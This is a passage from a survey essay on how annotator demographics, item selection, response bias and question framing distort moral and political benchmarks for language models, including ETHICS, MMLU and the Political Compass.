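Even the lower Latin American figure, 0.57, doesn't show that Latin Americans disagree with the labels more than Americans do. With only 80 acts, the ordinary margin of error runs from about 0.3 to just under 0.8, and it should be wider still because so few people rated them. The study also can't rank the smaller regions against each other.

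The finding about age is no stronger. The correlation was 0.69 for people in their fifties and 0.74 for people in their twenties, but the older group gave only 308 ratings. If two people in that group rated each act, the group's corrected correlation would be 0.85, above the 0.77 for people in their twenties.

The difference between native and non-native English speakers does remain after correcting for noise. The non-native speakers gave 2,157 ratings, an average of at least seven per act, so noise can't have lowered their correlation by much. Correcting for it raises the correlation from 0.62 to 0.68 at most, still clearly below the 0.77 for native speakers. Some of this difference may come from vocabulary, since the rules are in colloquial English and a reader who misses the tone of a phrase may rate a different act from the one the writer had in mind. The rest is probably label bias,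 which is fairly modest given that the items were chosen because people disagree about them.

### Annotators' politics

For political bias, the most useful comparison would be between the labels liberals and conservatives give the same moral items, but these studies offer very little of it. Santy and colleagues did not ask participants about their politics, and the annotator details that Galarnyk and colleagues obtained cover age, income, education and family but not political views. The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus does include data on its annotators' politics, available on request to encourage this kind of research. But the annotators were a handful of students who mostly lean the same way, so their labels can't show much about how conservatives would have labelled the comments.

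The nearest evidence is about offensive language. Santy and colleagues cite *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), by Maarten Sap and colleagues, as finding that annotators of different political affiliations rate the toxicity of tweets in African American English differently. Moral labels could easily show a similar split. One annotator might read a call to defund the police as concern about harm, and another as an attack on legitimate authority. This is a good reason to suspect political bias in the labels of the moral foundations datasets, but it doesn't show how large the bias is or which models it helps.

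### Models and younger, richer annotators

Galarnyk and colleagues looked for bias in models by comparing their answers with those of different groups of annotators. They used the 400 Social Chemistry rules that had 50 annotators each, drawn from a pool of 100 people. In August 2024 they put the same rules to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Annotators and models both estimated what share of people would probably agree with each rule, choosing from five options that ranged from under 1% to over 90%. The researchers then counted how many options separated the model's answer from the most common answer in each group of annotators. If the most common answer among annotators in their twenties was "75%–90%" and the model chose "50%", the distance was 1.

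Nine of the 11 models were closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those in their thirties. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models align with younger, wealthier adults. But the other three models, GPT-4o and the two Gemini models, were closest to people earning under $30,000, the poorest group in the study. The ranking doesn't show how much closer a model was to one group than to the next.

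A bigger problem is that the annotators hardly agreed with each other, with an alpha of −0.032, slightly worse than chance. Many of them might have been guessing, or most rules might have received much the same answer, which would make chance agreement high. Either way, the answers, including the most common answer in a small group, contain little information about how one rule differs from another. Only 15 annotators were in the $75,000–$100,000 band, and about half of them answered any given rule. With seven or eight people choosing among five options, one different answer can easily change the most common one. The researchers compared all 11 models with those same few people, so a fluke in the group's answers could affect every comparison. The eight models closest to this income band therefore provide much less evidence than eight independent results would.

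Group size may account for some of the other findings. All 11 models were closest to annotators who had never married and to those without children, and nine were closest to those with a bachelor's degree. These were the largest groups in their categories, with 56, 64 and 62 people. The most common answer in a larger group is less affected by chance, so a model that estimates public agreement reasonably well will tend to look closest to that group. The age result is harder to explain this way, since the pool had 38 people in their thirties and only 26 under 30.

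Even a reliable result would not quite measure the annotators' own moral views, because they were guessing what other people think. A supporter and an opponent of abortion could both estimate that half the public agrees with "It's okay to have an abortion", and the method would treat them as identical. Galarnyk and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, so the guesses probably reflect the annotators' own views to some unknown extent. Overall, the study is weak evidence that these models resembled younger annotators, and weaker evidence that they resembled richer ones.

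### American norms in French

One study found almost no disagreement between countries. In *HISTOIRESMORALES*, Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) translated Moral Stories, an English dataset of 12,000 short stories, into French. Each story has a norm, a situation, an act that follows the norm and one that breaks it. In one story, the norm is that not answering a parent's phone calls is hurtful. Todd is out with friends when his parents call. He can answer and promise to call back, or ignore them and go to a bar.

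The researchers asked four French annotators whether 500 of the norms fitted French life, and whether the good acts seemed moral and the bad ones immoral. For 98% of the norms, no more than one annotator objected. That figure should have been lower if annotators' nationality had a large effect on ordinary moral labels. The ETHICS researchers also checked some of their labels with annotators in India.

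But the French test was easy. The translation had already adapted the stories to France, changing Todd to Tanguy and a one-dollar tip to one euro. Moral Stories was also less American than it may seem, since Leteno and colleagues say its contributors came from different countries. The project's ten annotators were students, mostly in computer science, who may have more in common with American crowd workers than French pensioners do. The norms were mostly uncontroversial, and Leteno and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset leaves out subjects on which France and the United States strongly diverge, such as carrying weapons.

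Santy and colleagues tested items on which they expected people to disagree, while the French annotators saw mostly items on which few people would disagree. Both results are consistent with label bias mainly affecting contested items. A benchmark of rules about answering the phone and not stealing could keep its American labels in France with little harm, but one with many questions about guns, religion or the care of elderly parents probably could not.

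The French annotators also agreed less about particular acts than about norms. They rejected the label "immoral" for 4.2% of the supposedly bad acts and split evenly on another 7.2%. People in two countries can accept the same rule and still disagree about whether someone has broken it. Most answer keys record judgments of particular acts, so they may transfer between countries somewhat less well than the 98% figure suggests.

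## Which moral questions are asked and which are left out

The French annotators would probably have rejected more norms if the stories had covered subjects such as carrying weapons. The choice of items in a benchmark greatly affects how much people and models seem to disagree, and many makers of moral benchmarks have chosen items on which they expected agreement. This item bias is harder to spot than label bias, because nearly everyone may accept every answer in the key.

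### How ETHICS came to contain so few disputes

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples in five parts.

| Part | Approximate size | What the model must judge | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 27,000 | Whether a claim to deserve something, or a reason for treating someone differently, is reasonable | A seller deserves a customer's recommendation for selling him a nice truck |
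| Virtue ethics | 38,000 | Whether a character trait fits a scenario | "Honest", for someone who at once returned extra change |
| Deontology | 25,000 | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable | Refusing to walk a dog because the neighbours don't walk theirs |
| Utilitarianism | 23,000 pairs | Which of two situations is more pleasant | Eating a sour apple or a laundry pod |
| Commonsense morality | 22,000 | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong | Breaking into a building |

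Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the examples, after passing a qualification test. For the short commonsense items, a worker described one act that was clearly wrong and another that was not. The longer commonsense stories come from a Reddit forum where strangers judge users' conduct.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out contested moral questions in two ways. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed Reddit stories that were highly political or sexual. Then they discarded items on which people disagreed. Five other workers relabelled each short commonsense item, and it stayed only if at least four of them agreed. Justice and deontology items had to meet the same standard, while virtue items required all three workers to agree about a trait. A Reddit story needed at least 100 votes, with 95% or more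 for one verdict.

People enjoy different things, so workers on the utilitarian part ranked each set of situations by how pleasant a typical person from the US would find them. In one pair, a first date where the narrator's mother insists on text messages ranks above one where she insists on coming along. A family that expects a chaperone might not find the mother's company unpleasant, but the label can still be correct because it only describes a typical American.

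ETHICS leaves out contested moral questions, which suits its purpose of testing models on judgments that people widely share. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against using it for dilemmas or for matters on which people significantly disagree. A model that classified burglary as acceptable would have a serious fault whatever its political leaning. But a high score on ETHICS doesn't show that a model is neutral on the questions the dataset leaves out.

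With sexual and political stories removed, people who care a great deal about chastity or patriotism will probably find fewer of their concerns in the test than people who mainly care about harm and rudeness. Nobody can check how much was lost, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not save the raw data.

The four-out-of-five rule can also let through items on which people are divided. If a population splits evenly on an item, five people drawn at random will give at least four matching answers 37.5% of the time. An item that splits people 60–40 will pass 42% of the time, and about a fifth of the 60–40 items that pass will be labeled with the minority's answer. ETHICS probably contains few such items, since the workers were trying to write clear cases. But the rule cannot filter out items on which Americans agree with each other and people elsewhere disagree.

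### The check with Indian annotators

To look for cultural differences, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking Mechanical Turk workers in India relabel each short item in the commonsense test set. The majority answer matched the answer key 93.9% of the time. In an appendix, they suspect that many of the mismatches come from misunderstandings, including of idioms, and that culture may explain a few. In the main text, however, they present the same figure as a sign of "some disagreement about the ground truth across different cultures".

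The figure doesn't show how much of the remaining 6.1% is cultural. To find out, the researchers would have needed ten new American workers to relabel the same items. If the Americans had matched the key 99% of the time, language or culture would have had to explain about five points of the Indian gap, but at 94% there would have been almost nothing to explain. Hendrycks and colleagues report no such comparison. They could also have asked the Indian workers for their reasons, which would have helped separate those who misread an idiom from those who disapproved of the act.

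Even if culture accounts for all of the 6.1%, the difference is small. The check is good evidence that Indian and American crowd workers mostly agree about simple everyday acts. It is much weaker evidence that Indians and Americans agree about morality in general, because the researchers had already removed the questions on which the two groups were most likely to differ.

### What filtering does to the numbers

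Suppose the majorities in two populations, A and B, answer 100 moral questions. They agree on 98% of 80 easy items and on 50% of 20 contested ones. Their overall agreement is

0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 50% = 88.4%

If the builder removes the contested items, agreement rises to 98%, although nobody in either population has changed their mind.

Filtering removes much of the label bias. Answer keys from A and B would differ on between 11 and 12 of all 100 items but on only one or two of the 80 easy ones, so the choice of annotators hardly matters after filtering.

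But filtering also removes most of the test's power to detect a model's lean. Suppose one model always answers like A's majority, another always answers like B's, and the answer key comes from A. They score 100% and 88.4% on the full test, but 100% and 98% on the filtered test, a difference that a couple of misread items could hide. The second model will still give B's answers to users who ask about the contested questions.

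The same calculation applies to ETHICS, though nobody knows the right numbers to use. If a fifth of the moral questions people ask were contested, and Indian and American majorities agreed on half of those, the 93.9% agreement would fall to 0.80 × 93.9% + 0.20 × 50% = 85.1%.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored between 89.3% and 96.2% on the five parts of ETHICS after seeing a few solved examples. The Indian majority's 93.9% is within that range. When two models score this high, the one a few points ahead may only be better at reproducing North American and British labels, including the mistaken ones.

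There is also evidence that models differ more from people on questions that divide people, which are the kind that filtering removes. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models' judgments aligned with human judgments when people mostly agreed, but when people were divided, the models failed to reproduce the range of their judgments and drew on a narrower set of values.

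Some benchmarks keep contested items in a separate set. ETHICS includes about 1,000 Reddit stories on which voters split roughly evenly. Because these stories have no correct verdict, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models were less certain about them than about clear ones. Given a random pair of one contested and one clear story, the three models they tested were less certain about the contested one only 56%, 58% and 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The MoralChoice dataset, from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), also separates ambiguous scenarios from clear ones, and *Morality is Contextual* (2025) deliberately drew on the ambiguous ones. Separate sets let researchers report agreement on clear items without hiding the results on contested ones.

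### Wrong labels and missing context

People can also reject a label for reasons unrelated to their values. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both professionally trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the utilitarian, deontology and virtue parts. They disagreed with the crowd workers' labels on 19% of the utilitarian pairs, and judged that 17% of the utilitarian prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts needed more context to answer correctly. These figures are rough because the samples are small, and the disagreement rate across the whole utilitarian part could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%.

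They also found that 18% of the deontology prompts could be answered without ethics, just by knowing what is physically impossible. For example, if someone asks for a lift and the other person replies that they have no car, a model can accept the excuse without any view about duty.

None of these figures measures a difference in moral values, because the utilitarian items are about which situation is more pleasant. That is a question of psychology, and philosophers have no special knowledge of what a typical American enjoys. In one published pair, learning about a cancer diagnosis on one's birthday is labeled as more pleasant than learning about it at one's wedding. Someone can disagree with that ranking without having different moral values. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin don't report how often they agreed with each other, which would have helped to separate bad labels from pairs that are too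 close to judge.

Researchers can usually tell these problems apart by collecting more labels. If a label is an error, most new annotators from the same population will reject it. If it reflects local values, they will confirm it, but annotators from a population with different values will reject it. If the item lacks context, annotators within each population will probably disagree with one another, and supplying the missing fact should reduce that disagreement.

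A fact that changes the answer to a moral question can take only a few words to state. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, edited examples from Moral Stories so that the correct label changed, sometimes by altering only three to five words. The accuracy of a program trained on the original dataset fell from 99.8% to as low as 51%. When a question omits such facts, annotators have to guess them, probably from their own experience.

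Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also criticise the names of the benchmark's parts. Only hedonism, one form of utilitarianism, treats pleasure and pain as all that matters. Some utilitarians also give rules a central place, choosing those with the best consequences. So a higher score on "utilitarianism" than on "deontology" does not show that a model leans utilitarian. The model may just be better at predicting what people enjoy than at judging excuses.

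### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, also relabelled items from ETHICS to compare the reasons people and models give. They selected 100 items from each of the five parts, leaving out the many that a reader could answer from factual plausibility or a giveaway word. Three annotators from a pool of five, all with a broadly Central European background, labelled each item. In the commonsense, deontology and justice parts, they also chose reasons, such as harm or promise-keeping, from a list.

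Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all released in 2025, matched the annotators' majority on 88.9%, 88.7% and 88.3% of the items. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, but that figure measures agreement between individuals, not agreement with the majority. If three people choose between two answers and pairs of them agree 88.1% of the time, all three agree on about 82% of items. The average annotator was therefore on the majority side about 94% of the time, more often than any of the three models. This comparison slightly favors the annotators, because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority.

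The annotators and models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In one deontology item, somebody asks whether the narrator should pay cash at a toll booth, and the narrator says no because the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the deontology part, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%), and the three leading models chose "morally wrong" most often (57.0%). When annotators named a moral principle in this part, they most often chose promise-keeping, which the models chose much less often.

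Individual annotators also gave different reasons. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of chosen principles on a scale from 0 to 1. In the deontology part, it was only 0.265 between annotators and 0.235 between annotators and models, so much of the apparent gap between people and models is ordinary variation between judges. The shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is stronger evidence of a difference, though it is based on five people. A model's stated reasons also may not be what produced its answer.

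These results matter for choosing test items because people with different moral reasons often agree until they face a case where those reasons lead to different answers. Suppose a woman promised her dying father that she would never sell the family farm, and nobody in the family wants it any more. Someone who cares mainly about harm may see nothing wrong with selling, while someone who cares about promises may object. People would probably disagree about this case, so a benchmark that keeps only items with high agreement would tend to leave it out. Two models with different moral priorities could then get almost the same score on the remaining items.

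Machidon and colleagues do not report how often their annotators' majority matched the original ETHICS labels. That comparison would have extended the check with Indian annotators to Central Europeans and to all five parts of the dataset. It should be easy to make, because they kept the original items' identifiers.

### Asking about American standards

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues reused material from ETHICS in MMLU, a widely used test of 57 subjects from algebra to law (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). Each question in its Moral Scenarios subject describes two acts and asks which is clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". In one example, reprinted in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in one scenario and in the suburbs in the other.

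Asking about a named population's standards turns a moral question into a factual one. Answering "Is it wrong to drink alcohol?" requires a moral judgment, while answering "Do ordinary American standards condemn drinking alcohol?" requires knowing what Americans think. A devout Muslim and a bartender could give the same answer to the second question. *Position* (2026) describes this kind of task as predicting P(j | q, π), the probability of a judgment j on a moral question q in a population π, and distinguishes it from moral reasoning.

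With this wording, a survey of Americans could check the answers, so LaCroix and Luccioni's objection that a benchmark needs moral facts no longer applies. American labels also no longer have to be treated as representing world opinion. The only remaining question about label bias is whether the annotators represented American opinion well. The ETHICS workers, some of whom were Canadian or British, probably came close to doing so on such easy items.

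A test of how well a model knows American moral standards is weak evidence of the model's own values. A model could know those standards perfectly and reject them whenever a user asked for advice. A model trained mostly on Chinese text might lose points only because it knows less about the United States. *Skin-in-the-Game* (2024) includes a sample question about a narrator who locks the parents' gun safe while they sleep. A reader from a country where few homes contain guns may have to guess whether Americans would call this prudent or meddling.

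Models can take the instruction literally. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reproduces an answer in which a model decides that spending the grocery money on cannabis is wrong by American standards, partly because the drug is illegal. That answer relies on beliefs about American law as well as American morals, and several states had legalised cannabis by 2020.

For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators check 50 questions from each MMLU subject to see which require cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. All 50 from Moral Scenarios did, which the researchers attribute to the mention of US standards. The annotators also disagreed more about this subject than about any other, perhaps because some judged the scenario and others the instruction. Developers often translate MMLU to test models in other languages, but a Swahili translation of Moral Scenarios still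 tests models on American moral views rather than those of Swahili speakers.

### Topics and traditions

MMLU covers divisive moral topics in Moral Disputes, a separate subject from Moral Scenarios. The MMLU paper lists free speech, addiction and the death penalty under Moral Disputes, and physical violence and stealing under Moral Scenarios. Anyone who reports only the Moral Scenarios score therefore leaves out the divisive topics.

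Psychologists' tests can have similar gaps. *MoralBench* (2024) adapts a set of 132 short scenarios. Their authors excluded obviously political content and references to specific social groups because they wanted to keep political bias out of psychological research. This makes sense for studying how people's moral intuitions relate to their politics. The scenarios cover different moral foundations, so a test can leave out partisan issues and still include concerns that matter more to one side than the other.

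The benchmarks also draw on a narrow range of moral traditions. *MORABLES* (2025), which tests whether models can identify the moral of a fable, uses only Western fables and says this is likely to bias it toward Western values. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) tests how well models detect moral foundations in English texts, mainly from English-speaking countries, and attributes this narrow scope to a lack of cross-cultural datasets. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), research on biased outputs still relies on English benchmarks and Western cultural knowledge. Exceptions such as *CMoralEval*, which includes a principle of filial piety, do not make a typical English benchmark a fair sample of the world's moral concerns.

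Attempts to make a test fairer can further narrow the range of questions it asks. *MuBench* (2025), a general benchmark in 61 languages, removed every question that GPT-4o marked as culturally sensitive. GPT-4o often marked questions because they involved religion or regional knowledge, and human experts marked far fewer. Removing these questions probably made comparisons between languages fairer. But a moral benchmark that used the same procedure would lose many of its questions about religion, which are a good way to find out whether a model treats believers differently.

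When a model writes the items for a benchmark, its biases can enter the benchmark. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to generate 514 moral scenarios and noted that the model repeatedly defaulted to certain occupations. Occupations are easy to count, but a default to small families or secular households would be harder to notice because many readers would also take those for granted.

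One remedy is to plan the coverage before writing any items. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses a grid that crosses types of moral concern with social distance, from close relationships to distant ones. A builder who had written forty items about strangers and one about parents would see the imbalance in the grid. The grid takes its moral concerns from moral foundations theory, however, so the test will omit any concern that the theory omits.

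Builders can also state a benchmark's outlook openly. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) describes a general benchmark and a Christian version of it. Both cover the same seven dimensions of human flourishing with closely matched questions, but the grading model applies a different worldview in each. Because the topics are so similar, a gap between a model's two scores should mostly reflect the grading standard rather than the choice of questions.

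## How the form of a question changes the answer

Response bias can be mistaken for a moral or political lean even when an item is fair and its label is sound. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, θ is a model's actual position and b is its response bias.

Suppose a model has no lean (θ = 3 on a scale from 1 to 5) but tends to agree with statements (b = +1). Ignoring noise, it answers 4 to every statement. If all the statements point the same way, the model scores 4 and appears to share the view they favour. If half the statements point the other way, researchers flip the answers to those items, so a 4 counts as a 2, and the model correctly scores 3 overall.

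An ordinary item contributes θ + b to the score and a flipped item contributes θ − b. If r is the share of reversed items, then

score = θ + (1 − 2r)b

A model that agrees with everything will look conservative if most of the statements in a questionnaire are conservative, and liberal if most are liberal. Reversing a quarter of the items removes only half of this response bias from the score.

### Differences between models

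Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had already taken. Some of its neuroticism items are worded directly, such as "I worry about things", and others are reversed, such as "I keep my cool". People who agreed with one kind mostly disagreed with the other, and their average answers to the two kinds had a correlation of −0.82. Among models the correlation was +0.68, so models that gave high numbers for worrying also tended to give high numbers for keeping cool. Five models gave the same number to all 300 items.

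In their framework, response bias accounts for a share of the differences between respondents equal to (1 + correlation) / 2. For neuroticism, that share is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five personality traits, it was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

These percentages describe how models differ from one another, not the share of each answer that is bias. If every model had the same strong left lean, that lean would add nothing to the differences between them, and response bias could account for nearly all of those differences even if it were quite small. So the study can't rule out a lean that all models share. The response bias also went in both directions, with some models preferring high numbers and others low ones. Bias of this kind could easily lead to a false report that one chatbot is more conservative than another, but it is a poor explanation for most models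 leaning the same way.

Stronger models had less response bias. The researchers tested ten proprietary models in April and May 2026, including three versions of Claude and three of GPT-5.4. The average size of the bias was 0.23 for these models, 0.48 for open-weight models (which anyone can download) and 0.09 for the average person. The human figure somewhat understates the bias of individuals, because averaging thousands of people cancels out their individual habits. The proprietary models had about as much bias as the median individual on two of the five traits and roughly twice as much on two others. Newer models may well do better, but size alone made little difference among the open-weight models.

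These results concern personality and willingness to take risks. Meyer and colleagues did not test moral or political questionnaires, and they say it remains open whether the results extend to other subjects. The bias was clearly larger on the risk tests (0.51) than on the personality tests (0.30), so neither figure necessarily applies to questions about abortion. How much response bias could distort scores on moral or political questionnaires depends partly on how many reversed items they have.

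### Reversed items in political and moral questionnaires

The Political Compass has 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The website doesn't publish its scoring, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Eighteen statements count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis and one towards neither. On the economic axis, agreement counts as left-wing for nine statements and right-wing for nine, so a habit of agreeing cancels out. The social statements split 12 to 31, so by the formula above, about 44% of any response bias (1 − 2 × 12/43) stays in the social score.

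Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picks "strongly disagree" would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, where scores run from −10 to +10 and positive means authoritarian. The size of the social score fits the item counts, but its sign is probably reversed. Agreement is the authoritarian answer to the statements on racial superiority, one-party states and "an eye for an eye". When the researchers told models in a chat to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", agreement with several such statements rose and all 12 model versions moved towards the authoritarian end, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. If most of the social statements work like this, a model that habitually disagrees will look libertarian. This matters because earlier studies have usually placed chatbots on the libertarian left.

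Response bias affects the Moral Foundations Questionnaire differently. Its usual scoring averages the answers for each foundation and reverses none of them, so all of b stays in every score. But researchers who look for a political lean mostly compare one foundation with another, since liberals tend to put care and fairness well above loyalty, authority and purity. Suppose a model's actual positions are 4 on care and 2 on purity, on a five-point scale. With b = +0.5, it scores 4.5 and 2.5. The gap is still 2, but the model will seem more traditional than it is to anyone who compares its purity score with the average person's. With b = +1.5, care is capped at 5 and purity rises to 3.5, so the gap shrinks to 1.5 and the model looks less liberal than it is.

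### Are the profiles stable?

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (November 2026) seems to contradict Meyer and colleagues. In it, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues gave 22 models 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian and concluded that models have coherent and relatively stable profiles. They ran each questionnaire three times at each of several temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Personality scores hardly changed, while scores for depression and anxiety varied more.

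The two studies mostly don't conflict, because they use "stable" in different senses. Fedorinina and colleagues checked whether a model gives the same answers when asked the same questions again. A model that answers 4 to everything would pass that check. Meyer and colleagues themselves found that a model's response bias is steady within one type of questionnaire. In one of the explanations that Fedorinina and colleagues collected, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that it had no real self on which to base preferences, so it had settled on "always '1'". Answering that way would produce a very stable profile, though a model's account of its own answers is weak evidence about how it produced them.

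Two findings about Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly answers to a questionnaire's items correlate, are harder to reconcile. Meyer and colleagues found that alpha fell to about zero or below when half the items were reversed, but Fedorinina and colleagues report values between 0.75 and 0.89 on the BFI-2, a personality questionnaire in which half the items point each way. The newer models may have real dispositions of some kind. Or the difference may come from procedure, since Fedorinina and colleagues put the whole questionnaire into one prompt, where a model can keep its answers consistent. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern when they let open-weight models see earlier items, which counts somewhat against that explanation. Fedorinina and colleagues have released the models' answers, so other researchers could compare the ordinary and reversed items directly.

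### The Political Compass in 300 versions

The Political Compass test doesn't allow the answer "it depends". In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that this forced choice affects the results. The models they tested, which are now well out of date, gave different answers when they didn't have to choose an option, and their answers also changed with the wording of the instruction that forced a choice.

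Debevc and colleagues tested eight newer open-weight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. These models have between 1 and 32 billion parameters and are still far from the strongest. The researchers asked the questions in 14 languages and in 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and option order. They also reversed the order of the options and of their labels and averaged the results, so that a model that always picked the first option would score exactly in the centre.

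They then calculated how often each model's most probable answer was left-wing on the economic axis and how often it was libertarian on the social axis. Random answers would average 50%. On the social axis, they gave equal weight to statements where agreement is libertarian and statements where it is authoritarian, so a model can't raise its score by agreeing or disagreeing with everything.

| Model | Economic answers pointing left | Social answers pointing libertarian |
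|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 65% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% |

This is good evidence that the larger models' lean on this test is more than a habit of agreeing or of picking a certain option. The lean is also moderate. Gemma 3 27B gave the left-wing answer to about 13 of the 18 economic statements and the right-wing answer to the other five. The smallest model lands near the centre of the compass and could be mistaken for the most balanced of the eight, but its choices show no consistent political direction.

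The researchers also varied how the model gave its answer. In the direct version, they read the probability the model assigned to each option. In the chat version, which they ran only in English, the model first wrote a reply in its own words and then picked the option that matched it. They also ran the chat version on Qwen models with reasoning mode on. Compared with the direct version, ordinary chat moved the results 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction, and chat with reasoning moved them 1.91 and 1.54 points in the same directions. Only 12 prompts per model matched closely enough for this comparison, and the shifts for ordinary chat could be due to chance. In a much larger comparison of Qwen with and without reasoning, reasoning moved the economic score left by 0.33 points on average. Changing only the language shifted scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points,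 with no simple difference between widely and less widely used languages.

The same model can score as mildly or clearly left-wing depending on how it has to answer, and it isn't obvious which result is right. People who use a chatbot see written replies, which favors the chat version. But a written reply loses any qualifications when the model converts it into one of four options, such as "strongly agree". A crude search found qualifying phrases in 28.6% of the written answers.

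The four-point scale also mixes up which side a model takes with how strongly it takes it. When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, the share of economic statements to which it gave a "strongly" answer fell from 61% to 21%, while the share of its answers that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%. Its position on the compass would move noticeably towards the centre, though it had changed sides on very few statements. Similarly, a model that often answers "strongly" will look more radical than one that takes the same sides but chooses the milder options.

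### Labels, pronouns and foul smells

Option labels can also change the answers to forced-choice dilemmas. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers to moral questions. If a dilemma's traditional option is always "(A)", a model that tends to choose that label will look traditional. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". That is fair for studies that used a single layout, but less so for those that swap the options and average the results, as Bladon and Bent do.

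The grammatical subject of a sentence can also affect how models judge it. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) took 550 sentences from the justice part of ETHICS, such as "I deserve a big raise because I bring in lots of clients", and wrote 26 variants of each with different subjects. They asked nine models, including Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4o mini, whether each sentence was fair. The models called sentences about "you" unfair more often than the same sentences in the third person. They also favoured non-binary subjects and judged men most harshly. Grok 4 Fast, the most accurate of the nine, showed its strongest bias towards "fair" for sentences about one non-binary person (19.6% more likely) and towards "unfair" for sentences addressed to several men (22.9% more likely).

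The pronoun effect is a matter of form, because whether a sentence says "I" or "you" has little to do with the merits of a raise. Gender, however, is part of the content. If a model rates non-binary people as more deserving of raises than men, it has a bias that a political critic would be right to complain about, and rewording the item would not excuse it. But adding gender produced stilted sentences such as "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise", and some of the effect may come from the awkward wording.

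Even text unrelated to the question can change the answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw and colleagues added short unrelated stories, about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before items from three moral benchmarks. On dilemmas with no agreed answer, the stories changed the probability of each option by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When models judged everyday acts, unpleasant stories made them more likely to answer "wrong", by 48 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B. All the models except GPT-4.1 were small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

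On dilemmas with a clear right answer, much of the effect of an unpleasant story seems to come from having any extra text, rather than from the story's mood. Unpleasant stories made models up to 30 points less likely to choose the right answer than with no story, but only up to 9 points less likely than with a dull story about, say, getting ready for work. A benchmark that adds grim background stories to its questions could make a model look censorious, and if the questions are about sex or drugs, readers will probably take this for conservatism.

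### "No" to both questions

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example from research on moral dilemmas in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Models tended to answer "no" both when asked whether you leave the call to help and when asked whether you stay on it. These answers are incoherent, because someone who doesn't leave the call stays on it.

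*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports two separate tendencies in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, all now old. One is omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, which people also have but which was stronger in the models. The other is a preference for the word "no", which the human participants did not show. Cheung and colleagues trace both to the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Their first study compared the models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, according to a version of the paper titled *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. The second study had 474 participants.

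Asking both questions separates the two tendencies:

| Question | Answer from a preference for inaction | Answer from a preference for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Should I leave the meeting? | No | No |
| Should I stay in the meeting? | Yes | No |

Suppose that, over many such dilemmas, a model answers "yes" to the question about acting 20% of the time and to the question about not acting 40% of the time. A researcher who used only the first wording would report that the model favours action in 20% of cases, while one who used only the second would report 60%. The average, 40%, is a better estimate than either, because the model's preference for "no" lowers the first figure by 20 points and raises the second by 20.

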